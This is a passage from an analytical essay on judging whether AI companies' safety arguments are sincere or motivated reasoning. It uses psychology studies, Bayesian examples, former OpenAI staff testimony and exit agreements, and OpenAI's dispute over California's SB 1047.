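The model also gives a reason to protect dissenters in advance. Once people have invested in denial, nobody wants to hear from the colleague who keeps bringing up bad news. They may all be better off if they agree beforehand to protect her, for example through whistleblower rules. The signatories of the 2024 open letter on the right to warn wanted similar protections.

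According to Bénabou, the groups most at risk work on new and complex technologies that are usually profitable but carry a small chance of disaster, and their members have few ways out. Frontier AI companies seem to fit this description. An AI researcher can find another job quickly, but leaving wouldn't protect her from the effects of a catastrophe, which also depend on what rival companies do.

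But Bénabou's model shows only that denial could spread in this way, and he noted that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm. People at AI companies also talk about catastrophe constantly, so any denial would have to be narrower. They might accept that AGI could kill everyone while avoiding evidence that their own plan for preventing it isn't working.

### The mortgage bankers' own houses

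After the American housing market crashed in 2007–2009, many people assumed that Wall Street had known the mortgages it was packaging and selling were bad. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this assumption by looking at what bankers had done with their own homes.

The researchers took 400 mid-level managers in mortgage securitization, mostly from the guest list of an industry conference in early 2006, and traced their property deals through public records. They compared the managers with 400 lawyers who didn't practise property law and 400 stock analysts who didn't cover housebuilders. The analysts were a particularly useful comparison because they worked at similar firms and had also done well in the boom, so big bonuses alone couldn't explain a difference in who bought a second home.

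During 2004–2006, the bankers bought second homes and moved into more expensive houses, and their property investments did significantly worse than those of the lawyers and analysts. The difference was larger in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than around New York. If the bankers had known a crash was coming, they should have sold property, or at least stopped buying it.

This is strong evidence that these bankers didn't secretly expect house prices to collapse. It's weaker evidence about what they thought of the mortgages themselves, because they weren't subprime borrowers, and someone could have thought a particular bundle of loans was rubbish while feeling confident about house prices in general. Cheng and colleagues also couldn't see whether any of them had bet against housing in some other way.

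The study also can't show why the bankers were wrong. Their jobs may have made them optimistic, or optimists about housing may have chosen those jobs. Perhaps nobody could reasonably have seen the crash coming. People who spent all day with mortgage data did worse than lawyers, which looks a lot like wishful thinking, but they could have bought the same houses because of an honest mistake.

### Why honest people can look biased

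Kassarjian and Cohen reported in 1965 that smokers were less convinced than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking. Kunda points out that the smokers may have thought smoking was fairly safe before they read the report, and that this could be why they smoked. Their doubts therefore don't necessarily show that they didn't want to believe it.

Suppose a study is three times as likely to find harm if a habit is harmful as if it is safe. Before reading it, Anna thinks there's a 50% chance the habit is harmful, and Ben thinks there's a 10% chance. If the study finds harm, Anna should move to 75% and Ben to 25%. Both have followed the same rule, but Ben still thinks the habit is probably safe, so he will seem to Anna to be ignoring the evidence.

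It can even be reasonable for Ben to look harder for flaws in the study. If a result contradicts a lot of what someone already has good reason to believe, a mistake in the study becomes a more likely explanation. So being stricter with unwelcome evidence isn't proof of bias, although biased people do it too.

Psychologists call opinions like these prior beliefs. In the 1970s, critics argued that prior beliefs could explain every experiment offered as evidence of motivated reasoning. Kunda responded with an experiment in which men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. There was no such difference among men, who presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine, and the difference among women appeared only when the article described the risks as serious. Motivated reasoning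 explains this pattern more easily than prior beliefs do, because the women who consumed a lot of caffeine had something to lose if the article was true.

Nobody can run this experiment on AI companies, because people choose where to work. A researcher who already thought gradual release was safest when she joined OpenAI will remain less alarmed than her critics after reading the same incident reports, just as Ben would. Watching her react to one more incident won't show whether her prior belief came from years of wishful thinking or from careful study.

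### Four tests

Outsiders can still look for situations where an honest speaker and a biased one would probably behave differently. The experiments suggest four questions to ask about a safety rationale.

| Question | Sincere disagreement | Motivated reasoning | Bad faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the speaker keep the reason after it stops being useful? | Usually, or explains what changed | Often loses interest in it | Drops it |
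| Does the speaker apply it to inconvenient cases? | Yes | Tends to find exceptions | Only when someone is watching |
| Does the speaker's private conduct match it? | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Do informed people with no stake agree? | A fair number | Often fewer | Impossible to say, since liars can use good arguments |

The compute overhang argument, for example, stopped being useful when it would have counted against Altman's chip project. But people also drop arguments because the facts have changed or because they were wrong. It helps to check whether the speaker explained the change, and whether he changed his mind before or after the argument became inconvenient.

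An outsider can also compare how someone treats two cases at the same time. In a 1979 experiment that Kunda describes, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment one study suggesting that it deterred crime and another suggesting that it didn't. People complained about small samples and missing controls mainly in the study they disagreed with. A company would make the same mistake if it demanded proof that a model was dangerous but accepted a good demonstration as a sign that it was safe. But a strong prior belief can justify some of this unequal treatment, as it did for Ben.

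A double standard can be easier to spot when the same argument is applied to another industry. Loewenstein heard people object to a hospital's new policy on conflicts of interest, and wondered whether their objections would seem as ridiculous if they were about some other field. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the research that followed found motivated bias among physicians and financial planners. Someone could test an AI executive in a similar way by asking whether he would accept his own argument from a drug company. He may be able to point to a real difference between drugs and AI, but he should have to say what it is.

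The question about private conduct is useful for detecting lies but little else. The bankers passed this test because they bought houses, as did the agents whose secret valuations matched their sales pitch. Internal messages that match a company's public statements are good evidence that it isn't lying, but people who have deceived themselves also write sincere messages.

Disinterested people are most useful when they know as much as the people they are checking. At the online debating competitions, the adjudicators knew the motions and answered the same factual questions as the debaters. Their average answer fell between those of the two sides, roughly where one would expect unbiased people to be. AI has few such people, because many of those who understand frontier models work for a frontier company, used to work for one or are campaigning against one. The number who agree also matters,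 because a company can find a professor to support almost any position. Even if that professor reached the view honestly, this doesn't show that the company did.

### How far the evidence should move anyone

Some evidence sounds damning but should barely change anyone's mind, because it is about equally likely under either explanation. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, the likelihood of the evidence under the first explanation is divided by its likelihood under the second. Multiplying the starting odds of the first explanation against the second by this ratio gives the updated odds.

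The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose an observer thinks a company's safety arguments are equally likely to be motivated or sincere. The company then opposes a safety bill that would cost it a lot of money. A company with motivated arguments would do this 90% of the time, but a sincere one would do it 60% of the time, because it might easily think the bill was bad. Dividing 90 by 60 gives odds of 1.5 to 1 that the arguments are motivated, so the probability rises from 50% to only 60%.

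Next, the company drops one of its safety arguments just as it becomes inconvenient. If a company with motivated arguments would do that 60% of the time and a sincere one 20% of the time, the odds that this company's arguments are motivated triple. Starting from 50%, this evidence alone would raise the probability to 75%, and the two pieces of evidence together would raise it to about 82% (odds of 4.5 to 1).

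| What the company does | If motivated | If sincere | Odds of "motivated" multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes the costly bill | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Supports the costly bill | 10% | 40% | 0.25 |
| Drops an argument once it is inconvenient | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Keeps the argument anyway | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |

The observer would have learned much more from the company's support for the bill than they did from its opposition. Support would have cut the odds of motivated reasoning to a quarter, because few companies support an expensive law for the wrong reasons.

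The starting estimate still matters a lot. Someone who started with a 20% chance that the arguments were motivated would end up at about 53% after both pieces of evidence, while someone who started at 80% would end up at about 95%. They could disagree for years without either reasoning badly. We also can't use these numbers to distinguish motivated reasoning from bad faith, since a liar would probably drop an inconvenient argument at least as readily as someone who had fooled himself.

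Multiplying the likelihood ratios is valid only if each piece of evidence adds something new. If one policy team wrote five letters against the same bill after making one decision, the five letters are little more evidence than a single letter, which would multiply the odds by 1.5. Counting each letter separately would multiply the odds by about 7.6.

Critics can also go looking for the evidence they want. Suppose a company has made ten safety arguments that later became inconvenient, and a critic searches them for one that it dropped. Using the same invented figures, and treating the arguments as independent, the critic would almost certainly find one if the company's arguments were motivated, but he would also find one 89% of the time if they were sincere. Finding one therefore multiplies the odds of motivated reasoning by about 1.1 instead of 3. For the factor to be 3, he would have to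 pick the argument before checking whether the company had kept it.

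## How reliable former employees are as witnesses

Someone who resigns from an AI company over safety has picked a side, so the findings about auditors and debaters apply to her too. She will tell the story of her resignation dozens of times, often to sympathetic listeners, and her next job may depend on that story. If fifteen minutes of preparation can change what a debater thinks an opinion poll found, a year of interviews can presumably change what she remembers about a meeting.

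### Who speaks and who stays silent

According to Kokotajlo, OpenAI's AGI safety staff fell from about 30 to about 16 by August 2024. His count is the closest thing to a measure of how many of them gave up on the company. Goldman named eight people who left besides Sutskever and Leike, including the cofounder John Schulman. Kokotajlo had quit in April, so he probably relied on friends still at OpenAI for the later months, but the company didn't dispute the number in the statement Goldman quotes. Losing nearly half of a small specialist group within months is a lot, even in an industry with high turnover.

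The count is much weaker evidence of why they left. Kokotajlo suspected that the others shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it, but someone who has just quit for one reason can easily assume that others left for the same reason. Some may have wanted to found or join a start-up, earn more money or take a rest.

The Next Web lists the teams that OpenAI closed in later years. OpenAI dissolved the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left in October 2024. In February 2026 it disbanded the Mission Alignment team, the successor to Superalignment, after 16 months. OpenAI's safety head, Heidecke, also left in 2026 during a merger with the research organization. But closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work. OpenAI gave another leader, Glaese, a wider title, which The Next Web took as a sign that the company wanted safety to remain a named priority.

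Alarmed employees have a reason to leave and then speak publicly. Contented employees rarely write about their satisfaction, partly because the company's press office already promotes the company. Public testimony therefore tends to make staff look more worried than they are. But contracts, shares and the fear of lawsuits keep some alarmed people quiet, which has the opposite effect.

Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 employees are alarmed (all these numbers are invented). If 20 of them speak out and only 5 of the other 950 publicly defend the company, then 80% of those who speak publicly are alarmed, compared with 5% of the staff. If exit contracts silence 18 of the 20 critics, the public hears from 2 critics and 5 defenders, and the alarmed share drops to 29%. The staff's opinions are the same in both cases, so outsiders who don't know how many people the contracts silenced can learn very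 little about those opinions from counting critics.

### The exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign papers that included a promise not to criticize the company. It warned them in the same papers that if they refused to sign, they would lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who had seen the agreement, as saying that it bound people for life and that even acknowledging it existed would violate it.

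The secrecy of the agreement mattered as much as the promise not to criticize OpenAI. Those who had signed couldn't explain why they were quiet, so anyone who noticed how rarely former staff complained could reasonably have taken it as a good sign.

In an interview with Patel, *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Kokotajlo described how people came to sign the agreement. Several of his friends had signed on their last day without reading everything. He imagined that others had read it and decided OpenAI would never dare to enforce it. He said agreements like this are fairly common at technology companies, but employers more often offer a bonus for signing. OpenAI was instead threatening to take away pay that people had already earned.

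Kokotajlo and his wife talked it over, got legal advice and refused. He estimated that the shares they expected to lose were worth at least 85% of the family's net worth, The Decoder reported. Patel put their value at $2 million or more. Refusing left Kokotajlo free to criticize OpenAI, but he still could not reveal its secrets because he was bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

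Vox published the story in May 2024. OpenAI didn't deny that the clauses existed, but said it had never cancelled anyone's shares. Altman wrote that the provision should never have been in any document and that he was embarrassed. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Days later Vox published leaked documents, and Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk.

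Altman's signature makes his statement harder to believe, but doesn't disprove it. Kokotajlo's friends had signed papers without reading them, and Altman may have done the same. But a chief executive has lawyers to tell him what he is signing, and the power to take back vested shares is unusual enough that somebody would probably have mentioned it.

OpenAI backed down on May 23. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the company's message to former employees, which said it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. OpenAI said it would drop the non-disparagement clauses from its exit papers and release people from existing promises "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Kwon apologized for the distress the company had caused "great people who have worked hard for us".

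The exception for mutual agreements covers cases where OpenAI had also promised not to criticize the employee. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated such terms, so some of the best-informed potential critics may have remained bound. Vox also reported that OpenAI controlled who could take part in its tender offers, the occasional events where people could sell their shares for cash. Former employees who hoped to sell therefore still had a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

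*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* suggests a way to find out which former employees were still bound by non-disparagement agreements. Those who were free to criticize OpenAI could say so publicly, and readers could draw their own conclusions about those who didn't. The idea comes from internet companies that posted a notice saying they had never received a secret order to hand over customers' data. If such an order arrived, they could legally remove the notice, and careful readers would understand why. The post estimates that the agreements had bound hundreds of people and notes that few had publicly confirmed their release.

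Because of these agreements, the silence of former OpenAI staff before May 2024 is almost no evidence that they were happy with the company, and it isn't evidence that they were unhappy either. Even someone with no complaints had good reason to sign, since they had no criticism to withhold and refusing meant giving up a lot of money.

### What a sacrifice proves

Scott Alexander, a blogger who later worked with Kokotajlo on a forecast called AI 2027, told Patel that the refusal was an "incredibly strong sign of honesty and competence". The refusal isn't much evidence of competence, but he is right about honesty, because very few people would give up most of their family's wealth to keep the right to say something they didn't believe.

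If former employees gave up money to leave an AI company because they believed its safety arguments had become rationalizations, readers can be sure they meant it. Their claims should still be checked against other evidence, because a sincere witness can be mistaken.

The same point follows from the likelihood ratios in the previous section. Suppose a sincere critic would refuse the money 10% of the time and an insincere one 1% of the time (again, invented figures). A refusal then multiplies the odds that a critic is sincere by ten. But if sincere critics would refuse 10% of the time whether they are right or wrong, a refusal doesn't change the odds that a sincere critic is right.

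The people with the most extreme views may even find it easiest to refuse. Kokotajlo told Patel that he refused partly because he thought a "crazy superintelligent transformation" would probably come by the end of the decade, and he asked himself what he would rather have when it was over. Two million dollars is worth much less to someone who expects the world to be unrecognizable in six years than to someone planning for retirement. So if companies make criticism expensive, the remaining critics will tend to be those who expect AGI soonest, whether or not they have good reason to.

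Kokotajlo is frank about how much he gave up. He said that he had plenty of money after two years at OpenAI, and that losing the shares made basically no difference to his family's well-being. OpenAI later promised not to cancel them, but his sincerity depends on what he expected at the time, which was to lose the shares and get "a little news story". He said he had been more afraid than he needed to be, especially of accidentally breaking the law.

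Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, probably lost his shares. As Kokotajlo understands it, Aschenbrenner had no vested equity because he had been at the company less than a year, but OpenAI offered to let him vest if he signed. He refused.

Coxon gave up shares too. He told Axios that he quit Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, and had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI. Giving up the equity makes it easier to believe he is frightened. But he was mainly worried about what competition would do to Anthropic in future, when people under pressure to race would "have to cut corners". His sacrifice doesn't make that forecast more accurate, and four months is not long to learn how a company behaves under pressure.

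A better way to judge forecasts is by the forecaster's record. In 2021, before he joined OpenAI, Kokotajlo published a post predicting the next five years of AI progress. Alexander told Patel that it was almost exactly right. Kokotajlo replied that this exaggerated a little, since he had got "a bunch of stuff right, a bunch of stuff wrong". Alexander was promoting their joint project at the time, so he isn't a neutral judge. Kokotajlo had the same incentive to exaggerate but didn't, which counts in his favor as a witness. Still, his record of predicting AI progress doesn't show that he can tell what Altman was thinking.

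### How honest leavers can still mislead

Hindsight is probably the most common problem. Kokotajlo told Goldman that his concerns about OpenAI's culture began before the board fired Altman in November 2023, and that the removal of three safety-focused board members "sort of sealed the deal". He regretted not leaving earlier. His account may be accurate, but someone who has since resigned will remember early doubts more readily than the days when things seemed fine, much as Kunda's students remembered whichever marks suited them. A message to a friend from the summer of 2023 would be better evidence of what he thought then than an interview from 2024.

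People who leave also need to believe that leaving was right. According to Bot Mutiny, Robinson wrote that "perhaps I should have stayed and fought" for changes to OpenAI's staffing and culture, but that he and his colleagues were too busy. He deserves credit for raising the question, but his description of the company also excuses his departure, so he has a reason to remember the place as a little more hopeless than it was. Those who stayed have the opposite problem, because they need to believe they can still do some good.

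Some former employees go on to work for competitors. TechBriefly (2026) reports that Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's safety research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in mental distress, joined Anthropic. Sutskever and Amodei both run companies that compete with OpenAI. A rival's employee benefits when people think her old company is careless. But someone who honestly thinks OpenAI is careless and still wants to work on frontier models has few places to go, and will naturally pick the one she considers most careful. So her opinion may have come first and led her to the new job. The best evidence of this is what she said or wrote before she had the offer. The same test applies to the bankers who may have been optimistic about housing before they joined the mortgage business.

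Other former employees make a career of warning people. Fortune reported that Brundage planned to start or join a policy nonprofit, partly because warnings about AI are, in his words, "often dismissed as hype when they come from industry". Kokotajlo now directs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI. Goldman notes that critics of the AI safety community point to funding from organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible. Many people in the movement worry about human extinction. An organization set up to warn about AGI would struggle to raise money if its staff concluded that AGI was harmless. Kokotajlo sees the same kind of pressure at OpenAI, and he is no more immune to it than anyone else. Far less money is involved in warning about AI, but in the negotiation experiment even the agents on flat pay came to believe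 their own side.

Finally, most employees see only a small part of a large company. Kokotajlo said it felt as though Altman and Brockman had been "consolidating power" since the board crisis, but he also told Goldman that he had no access to what was happening behind the scenes. He worked on governance research, so he was well placed to notice which papers the communications staff held up, but not to know what happened in the boardroom. People who left later aren't necessarily better informed, since many staff could work at a frontier company for years without attending a meeting where its leaders decide whether to release a model.

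### Whether critics should declare their shares

Robinson's essay provoked a cruder objection. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, collects the online reaction. One commenter proposed a rule requiring anyone who announces they have left an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how much they have cashed out. The commenter joked that people find their moral compass once their grandchildren no longer need to work. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, most of the comments questioned Robinson himself. One summed up his position as having made enough money in AI to say what he liked about it.

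One of Robinson's defenders replied that people without money don't dare to tell the truth, but that needing money to speak doesn't make their claims false. That seems logically right to me, and the sneer gives the next person another reason to keep quiet.

Disclosure would still be useful. It takes little effort, and academics and financial journalists do it all the time. But readers would have to think about what the numbers mean, because shares can bias a critic in either direction. Someone who still owns a lot of OpenAI stock has a reason to say nothing, because a scandal or a strict new law could lower the price. Fortune (2026) interviewed a former OpenAI researcher named Ho who had just started his own company and couldn't yet sell his vested OpenAI shares. He said they made up a "huge proportion of my net worth", and he was stressed about what would happen to them.

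Some commenters suspected the reverse, that Robinson's essay was guerrilla marketing for OpenAI's planned share sale, since frightening descriptions of AI also make it sound powerful. It would help to test these theories if critics disclosed how many of their shares they still hold, because a critic who has sold them all gains nothing from hype, and one who has kept them all hasn't cashed out.

Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, but wrote that the decision to speak was "mine alone". A publicist can improve an essay's wording and timing but can't change the underlying facts, such as how long OpenAI took to shut down a training run.

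Wealth also affects which former employees speak out. If only people with savings can afford to speak, the public will hear mostly from well-paid researchers. Contractors and junior staff may have seen different things, but they have much less to live on while they look for another job.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026

In early October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They soon posted a letter to the company's safety oversight groups disputing the reasons. Chan (2026) sets out both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

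OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". 爱范儿 reports an earlier statement in which a spokesperson said they had handled the information outside company procedures and broken the trust the company's work depends on. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the information was.

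Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him more details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three of them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

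These accounts conflict less than they appear to. If OpenAI's rules left it to somebody else to decide what was sensitive, Balesni could have removed everything he considered sensitive, and so acted responsibly by his own standards, but still broken the policy. OpenAI may also have enforced a rule against these three that it would not have enforced against colleagues who caused less trouble. Nobody can judge this without knowing what they sent and to whom.

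Joshua Achiam, who had led the Mission Alignment team and left OpenAI in July, made much the same point. He didn't think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but wrote that whether such a damaging step could be justified depended crucially on the type of information. He is a useful witness because he knew the company well and conceded something to each side. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, was much surer, and treated the dismissals as showing that self-policing is dangerous. Koch helps AI whistleblowers to speak out, so this is roughly the conclusion one would expect.

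OpenAI had fallen out with safety researchers over sharing information before. When it dismissed Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak in 2024, he said that discussions with outsiders like his were normal at the company. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi reports that several dozen former colleagues confirmed this, and thought the case against him had no merit.

A critic will see a pattern of OpenAI using confidentiality rules to get rid of inconvenient people. A defender can answer that safety researchers share more with outsiders than other staff do because their job includes working with outside testers and rival labs, so they will break such rules more often even if the company applies them fairly. It would help decide between these explanations to know how many people outside the safety teams had shared similar material and how OpenAI treated them.

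The dismissals could make future testimony worse, even if OpenAI was entirely in the right. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's communication about them had weakened a culture in which people felt able to disagree openly. Outside investigators like METR depend on employees who will talk to them frankly. An engineer who has just seen a colleague lose his job over how he spoke to METR may answer the next question as briefly as possible.

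### What former staff are in a position to know

Former employees are most reliable about things they saw, heard or asked for themselves, especially when someone else could check them. The examples below are ordered roughly from the strongest kind of claim to the weakest.

| Kind of claim | Example | Could the witness know? | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event | Saunders says he could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls | Yes | Security records, other engineers |
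| A promise | Twelve former employees say executives stressed nonprofit control | Yes | Recruitment emails, public statements |
| A refused request | Members of the Superalignment team say managers denied them chips | Yes | Budget records |
| Colleagues' reasons for leaving | Kokotajlo suspects they shared his fears | Partly | Asking them |
| The employer's motive | Balesni believes OpenAI fired him for prioritizing safety | Mostly by guesswork | Messages between the people who decided |

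Even the good kinds of claim often include an interpretation. A safety researcher whose manager turns down her request for chips can say with confidence that he refused, but she will also easily conclude that the company doesn't care about safety. To know whether he would have treated her better if she had worked on something else, she would need to see what other teams asked for and got. TechBriefly reports that OpenAI also denied or cut funding requests from researchers working on projects other than language models, and that the teams behind its image and video generators were short of resources.

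Motives are the hardest thing for a former employee to report reliably, because she usually has to infer them from conduct and has already formed an opinion of the people in charge by the time she resigns. She can still help a great deal with the four tests for telling honest reasons from convenient ones, which depend on what an executive said, when he said it and whether he later made an exception for himself. If she kept her notes, she can often supply those facts. Kokotajlo's theory about why OpenAI's leaders wanted to win the race is an intelligent colleague's guess, but anyone could check his account of the exit papers once Vox had published them.

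## OpenAI's case against SB 1047 and two former employees' reply

Former employees mostly describe meetings and decisions that outsiders can't see, but the argument over SB 1047 was public. OpenAI explained its opposition in a letter of August 21, 2024, and Saunders and Kokotajlo replied the next day. Anyone can compare both letters with the bill, so if OpenAI's arguments about regulation had become rationalizations, the signs should be easier to find here than almost anywhere else.

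OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 proves little by itself. It's more useful to check how well the company's reasons match the bill's provisions and which obvious points it left out.

### What the final bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill and amended it in mid-August after the industry complained. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) reported that he replaced a criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one and dropped a proposed state regulator. OpenAI wrote its letter six days after the main amendments passed committee, so it's fair to judge the letter against the final text.

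The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered only very large models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million at market prices for computing power. A company that further trained somebody else's covered model became responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

The bill dealt with "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere didn't count. Developers of covered models had to:

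- protect the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut down its training and every copy under their control;
- write a safety and security protocol explaining how they would test for critical harms and prevent them, and publish it with trade secrets and dangerous details removed;
- keep a model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

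Under SB 1047, companies would have written their own protocols and would not have needed a license. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called this the "bare minimum for effective regulation".

The attorney general could sue companies that broke the rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained on $200 million of computing power, the maximum fine would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a violation before it did any harm.

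The bill also prohibited developers from stopping or punishing employees who tried to warn the attorney general or the state labor commissioner about a violation or an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Employees needed only reasonable cause for concern, and could report a dangerous model even if the company had broken no law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told The Markup (*Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill*, 2024) that she had helped add these protections because industry insiders said punitive non-disclosure agreements had silenced them.

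### Whether national security belongs to Washington

In OpenAI's (2024) letter to Wiener, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon supported the bill's aim of making frontier models safe but argued that the federal government should regulate them. The bill dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which he said federal agencies have the expertise and resources to manage. He warned that if states competed with those agencies for the few people who understand such risks, national policy would become more fragmented and less effective.

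This is Kwon's best argument. A state attorney general would struggle to judge whether a company had taken reasonable care to stop its model from helping someone make a pathogen, and would have to hire experts who could.

But the bill left most of the technical work to developers, who had to design their own tests and safeguards and consider federal guidance in doing so. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom dated the same day as Kwon's, Anthropic (2024) pointed out that California could use that guidance in its own regulations. Anthropic agreed that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle these risks, but worried that Congress wouldn't act in time.

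Kwon also compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which he said the federal government primarily regulates. The internet is an awkward example because California has its own privacy laws. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two members of Congress from California who opposed SB 1047, recalled defending those laws against federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject.

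Kwon wins the exchange over national security, mainly because Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, never answered his argument. They instead discussed whether the federal efforts were good enough, but California could be the wrong government for the job even if no other government was doing it.

### Whether developers would leave California

Kwon wrote that SB 1047 would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". He also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere "or simply not release models in California", but he didn't say that OpenAI would do either.

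Saunders and Kokotajlo called these fears "contrived". They wrote that OpenAI had raised the same fears about the European Union's AI Act and that the exodus hadn't happened. They pointed out that the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based. Wiener had made the same point, according to Brice, and called the threat to leave a "tired argument".

The last point removes most of the worry that companies would leave California. If OpenAI had paid to move its San Francisco offices to Texas, it would still have had every duty in the bill unless it also stopped selling to Californians.

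But a company can keep its offices in California and still withhold a model from Californians. In an August 7 letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren gave the example of Meta, which had just decided not to release some of its advanced models in Europe. She blamed precautionary rules there. Kwon cited this letter, but Saunders and Kokotajlo didn't address the example.

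The former employees' European precedent is weaker than it looks. They linked to a May 2023 Reuters article about Altman's threat to leave Europe, and OpenAI did stay. But when they replied in August 2024, the AI Act had only come into force that month and its rules for general-purpose models wouldn't apply for another year, so the example showed only that OpenAI hadn't left yet.

Elon Musk's position is better evidence against the predicted exodus from California. Digital Trends' *OpenAI gets called out for opposing a proposed AI safety bill* reported that he had threatened to move the headquarters of X and SpaceX to Texas to escape California regulation, but wrote that the state should "probably pass" SB 1047. Musk was suing OpenAI and may have welcomed a chance to disagree with it. But the bill would have applied to his own AI company, xAI, and if someone so ready to leave could accept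 it, most other developers probably could too.

Saunders and Kokotajlo were right that a mass exodus was unlikely, but they didn't show that the fear of one was contrived, meaning that OpenAI had invented it. Companies often exaggerate how a new rule will affect them, and their executives may well believe the exaggeration.

### Whether federal efforts were enough

Kwon noted that the Biden administration had already issued an executive order on AI and obtained voluntary safety commitments from the leading companies. OpenAI had also backed three bills in Congress. By Kwon's description, one would give congressional backing to the new US AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to AI research resources, and the third would teach people about AI.

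None of the three, as he described them, would have required OpenAI to test a model or publish a safety plan. He wrote that the voluntary commitments had "reinforced our existing practices", which suggests that OpenAI hadn't needed to change much. In the same passage he wrote that the company had "signed on to" the executive order, though a company can't sign an executive order, and the commitments came before it. The wording made promises sound more like law, but it was probably a slip, since he gave the right sequence earlier in the letter.

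Saunders and Kokotajlo called the federal efforts "woefully inadequate" because they didn't protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They were right, as is clear from Kwon's own list alone.

Saunders and Kokotajlo then added that the federal efforts were clearly no substitute for SB 1047, "and OpenAI knows as much". Kwon presumably knew what was in the bills his company had endorsed, but he hadn't called them a substitute. He had said that they were encouraging and that the federal government should lead. Someone can know that Congress has done very little so far and still sincerely think it's worth waiting for. Saunders and Kokotajlo didn't offer the evidence they needed, such as a memo or a conversation, to show that OpenAI knew waiting was hopeless.

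The two former employees also overgeneralized when they wrote that Congress had "explicitly said" it wasn't willing to pass meaningful AI regulation. They linked to an article about Steve Scalise, then the House majority leader. He had a lot of influence over which bills reached a vote, but he couldn't speak for both chambers.

The prediction behind the claim was reasonable. Fortune (2024) had reported in July that federal efforts were struggling in an election year. Government Technology quoted Wiener telling reporters that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology regulation "since computers used floppy disks". Lofgren disagreed, but she belonged to the minority party in the House and couldn't bring a bill to a vote on her own.

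Saunders and Kokotajlo's strongest answer was that if Congress ever did act, it could override California's law. Section 22609 of the bill, which Kwon didn't mention, already exempted cases where federal law preempts it.

Preferring federal rules wasn't enough to justify Kwon's position. He needed to show that a California law would be worse than no law while everyone waited for Congress. If Congress passed a strong AI law in 2026, it could replace SB 1047, and companies would have been under California's rules for only a year or two. If Congress did nothing for ten years, a company that sincerely wanted regulation would have been glad that California had acted.

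In opposing SB 1047, Kwon warned of a "patchwork of state laws". The bill would have been only one state's law, but if New York and Texas had followed with their own rules, companies might have faced three kinds of audit for the same model. That would have been a real burden, but Kwon didn't explain why it would outweigh the danger of having no binding rules for models he agreed could be dangerous.

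### OpenAI's own promises

Saunders and Kokotajlo also argued that the bill would mostly require what AI developers, including OpenAI, had already promised to do. They cited the White House commitments and similar ones companies made at a summit in Seoul. The main difference, they wrote, was that SB 1047 would make developers show the public that they were keeping their promises, and hold them to account if they weren't.

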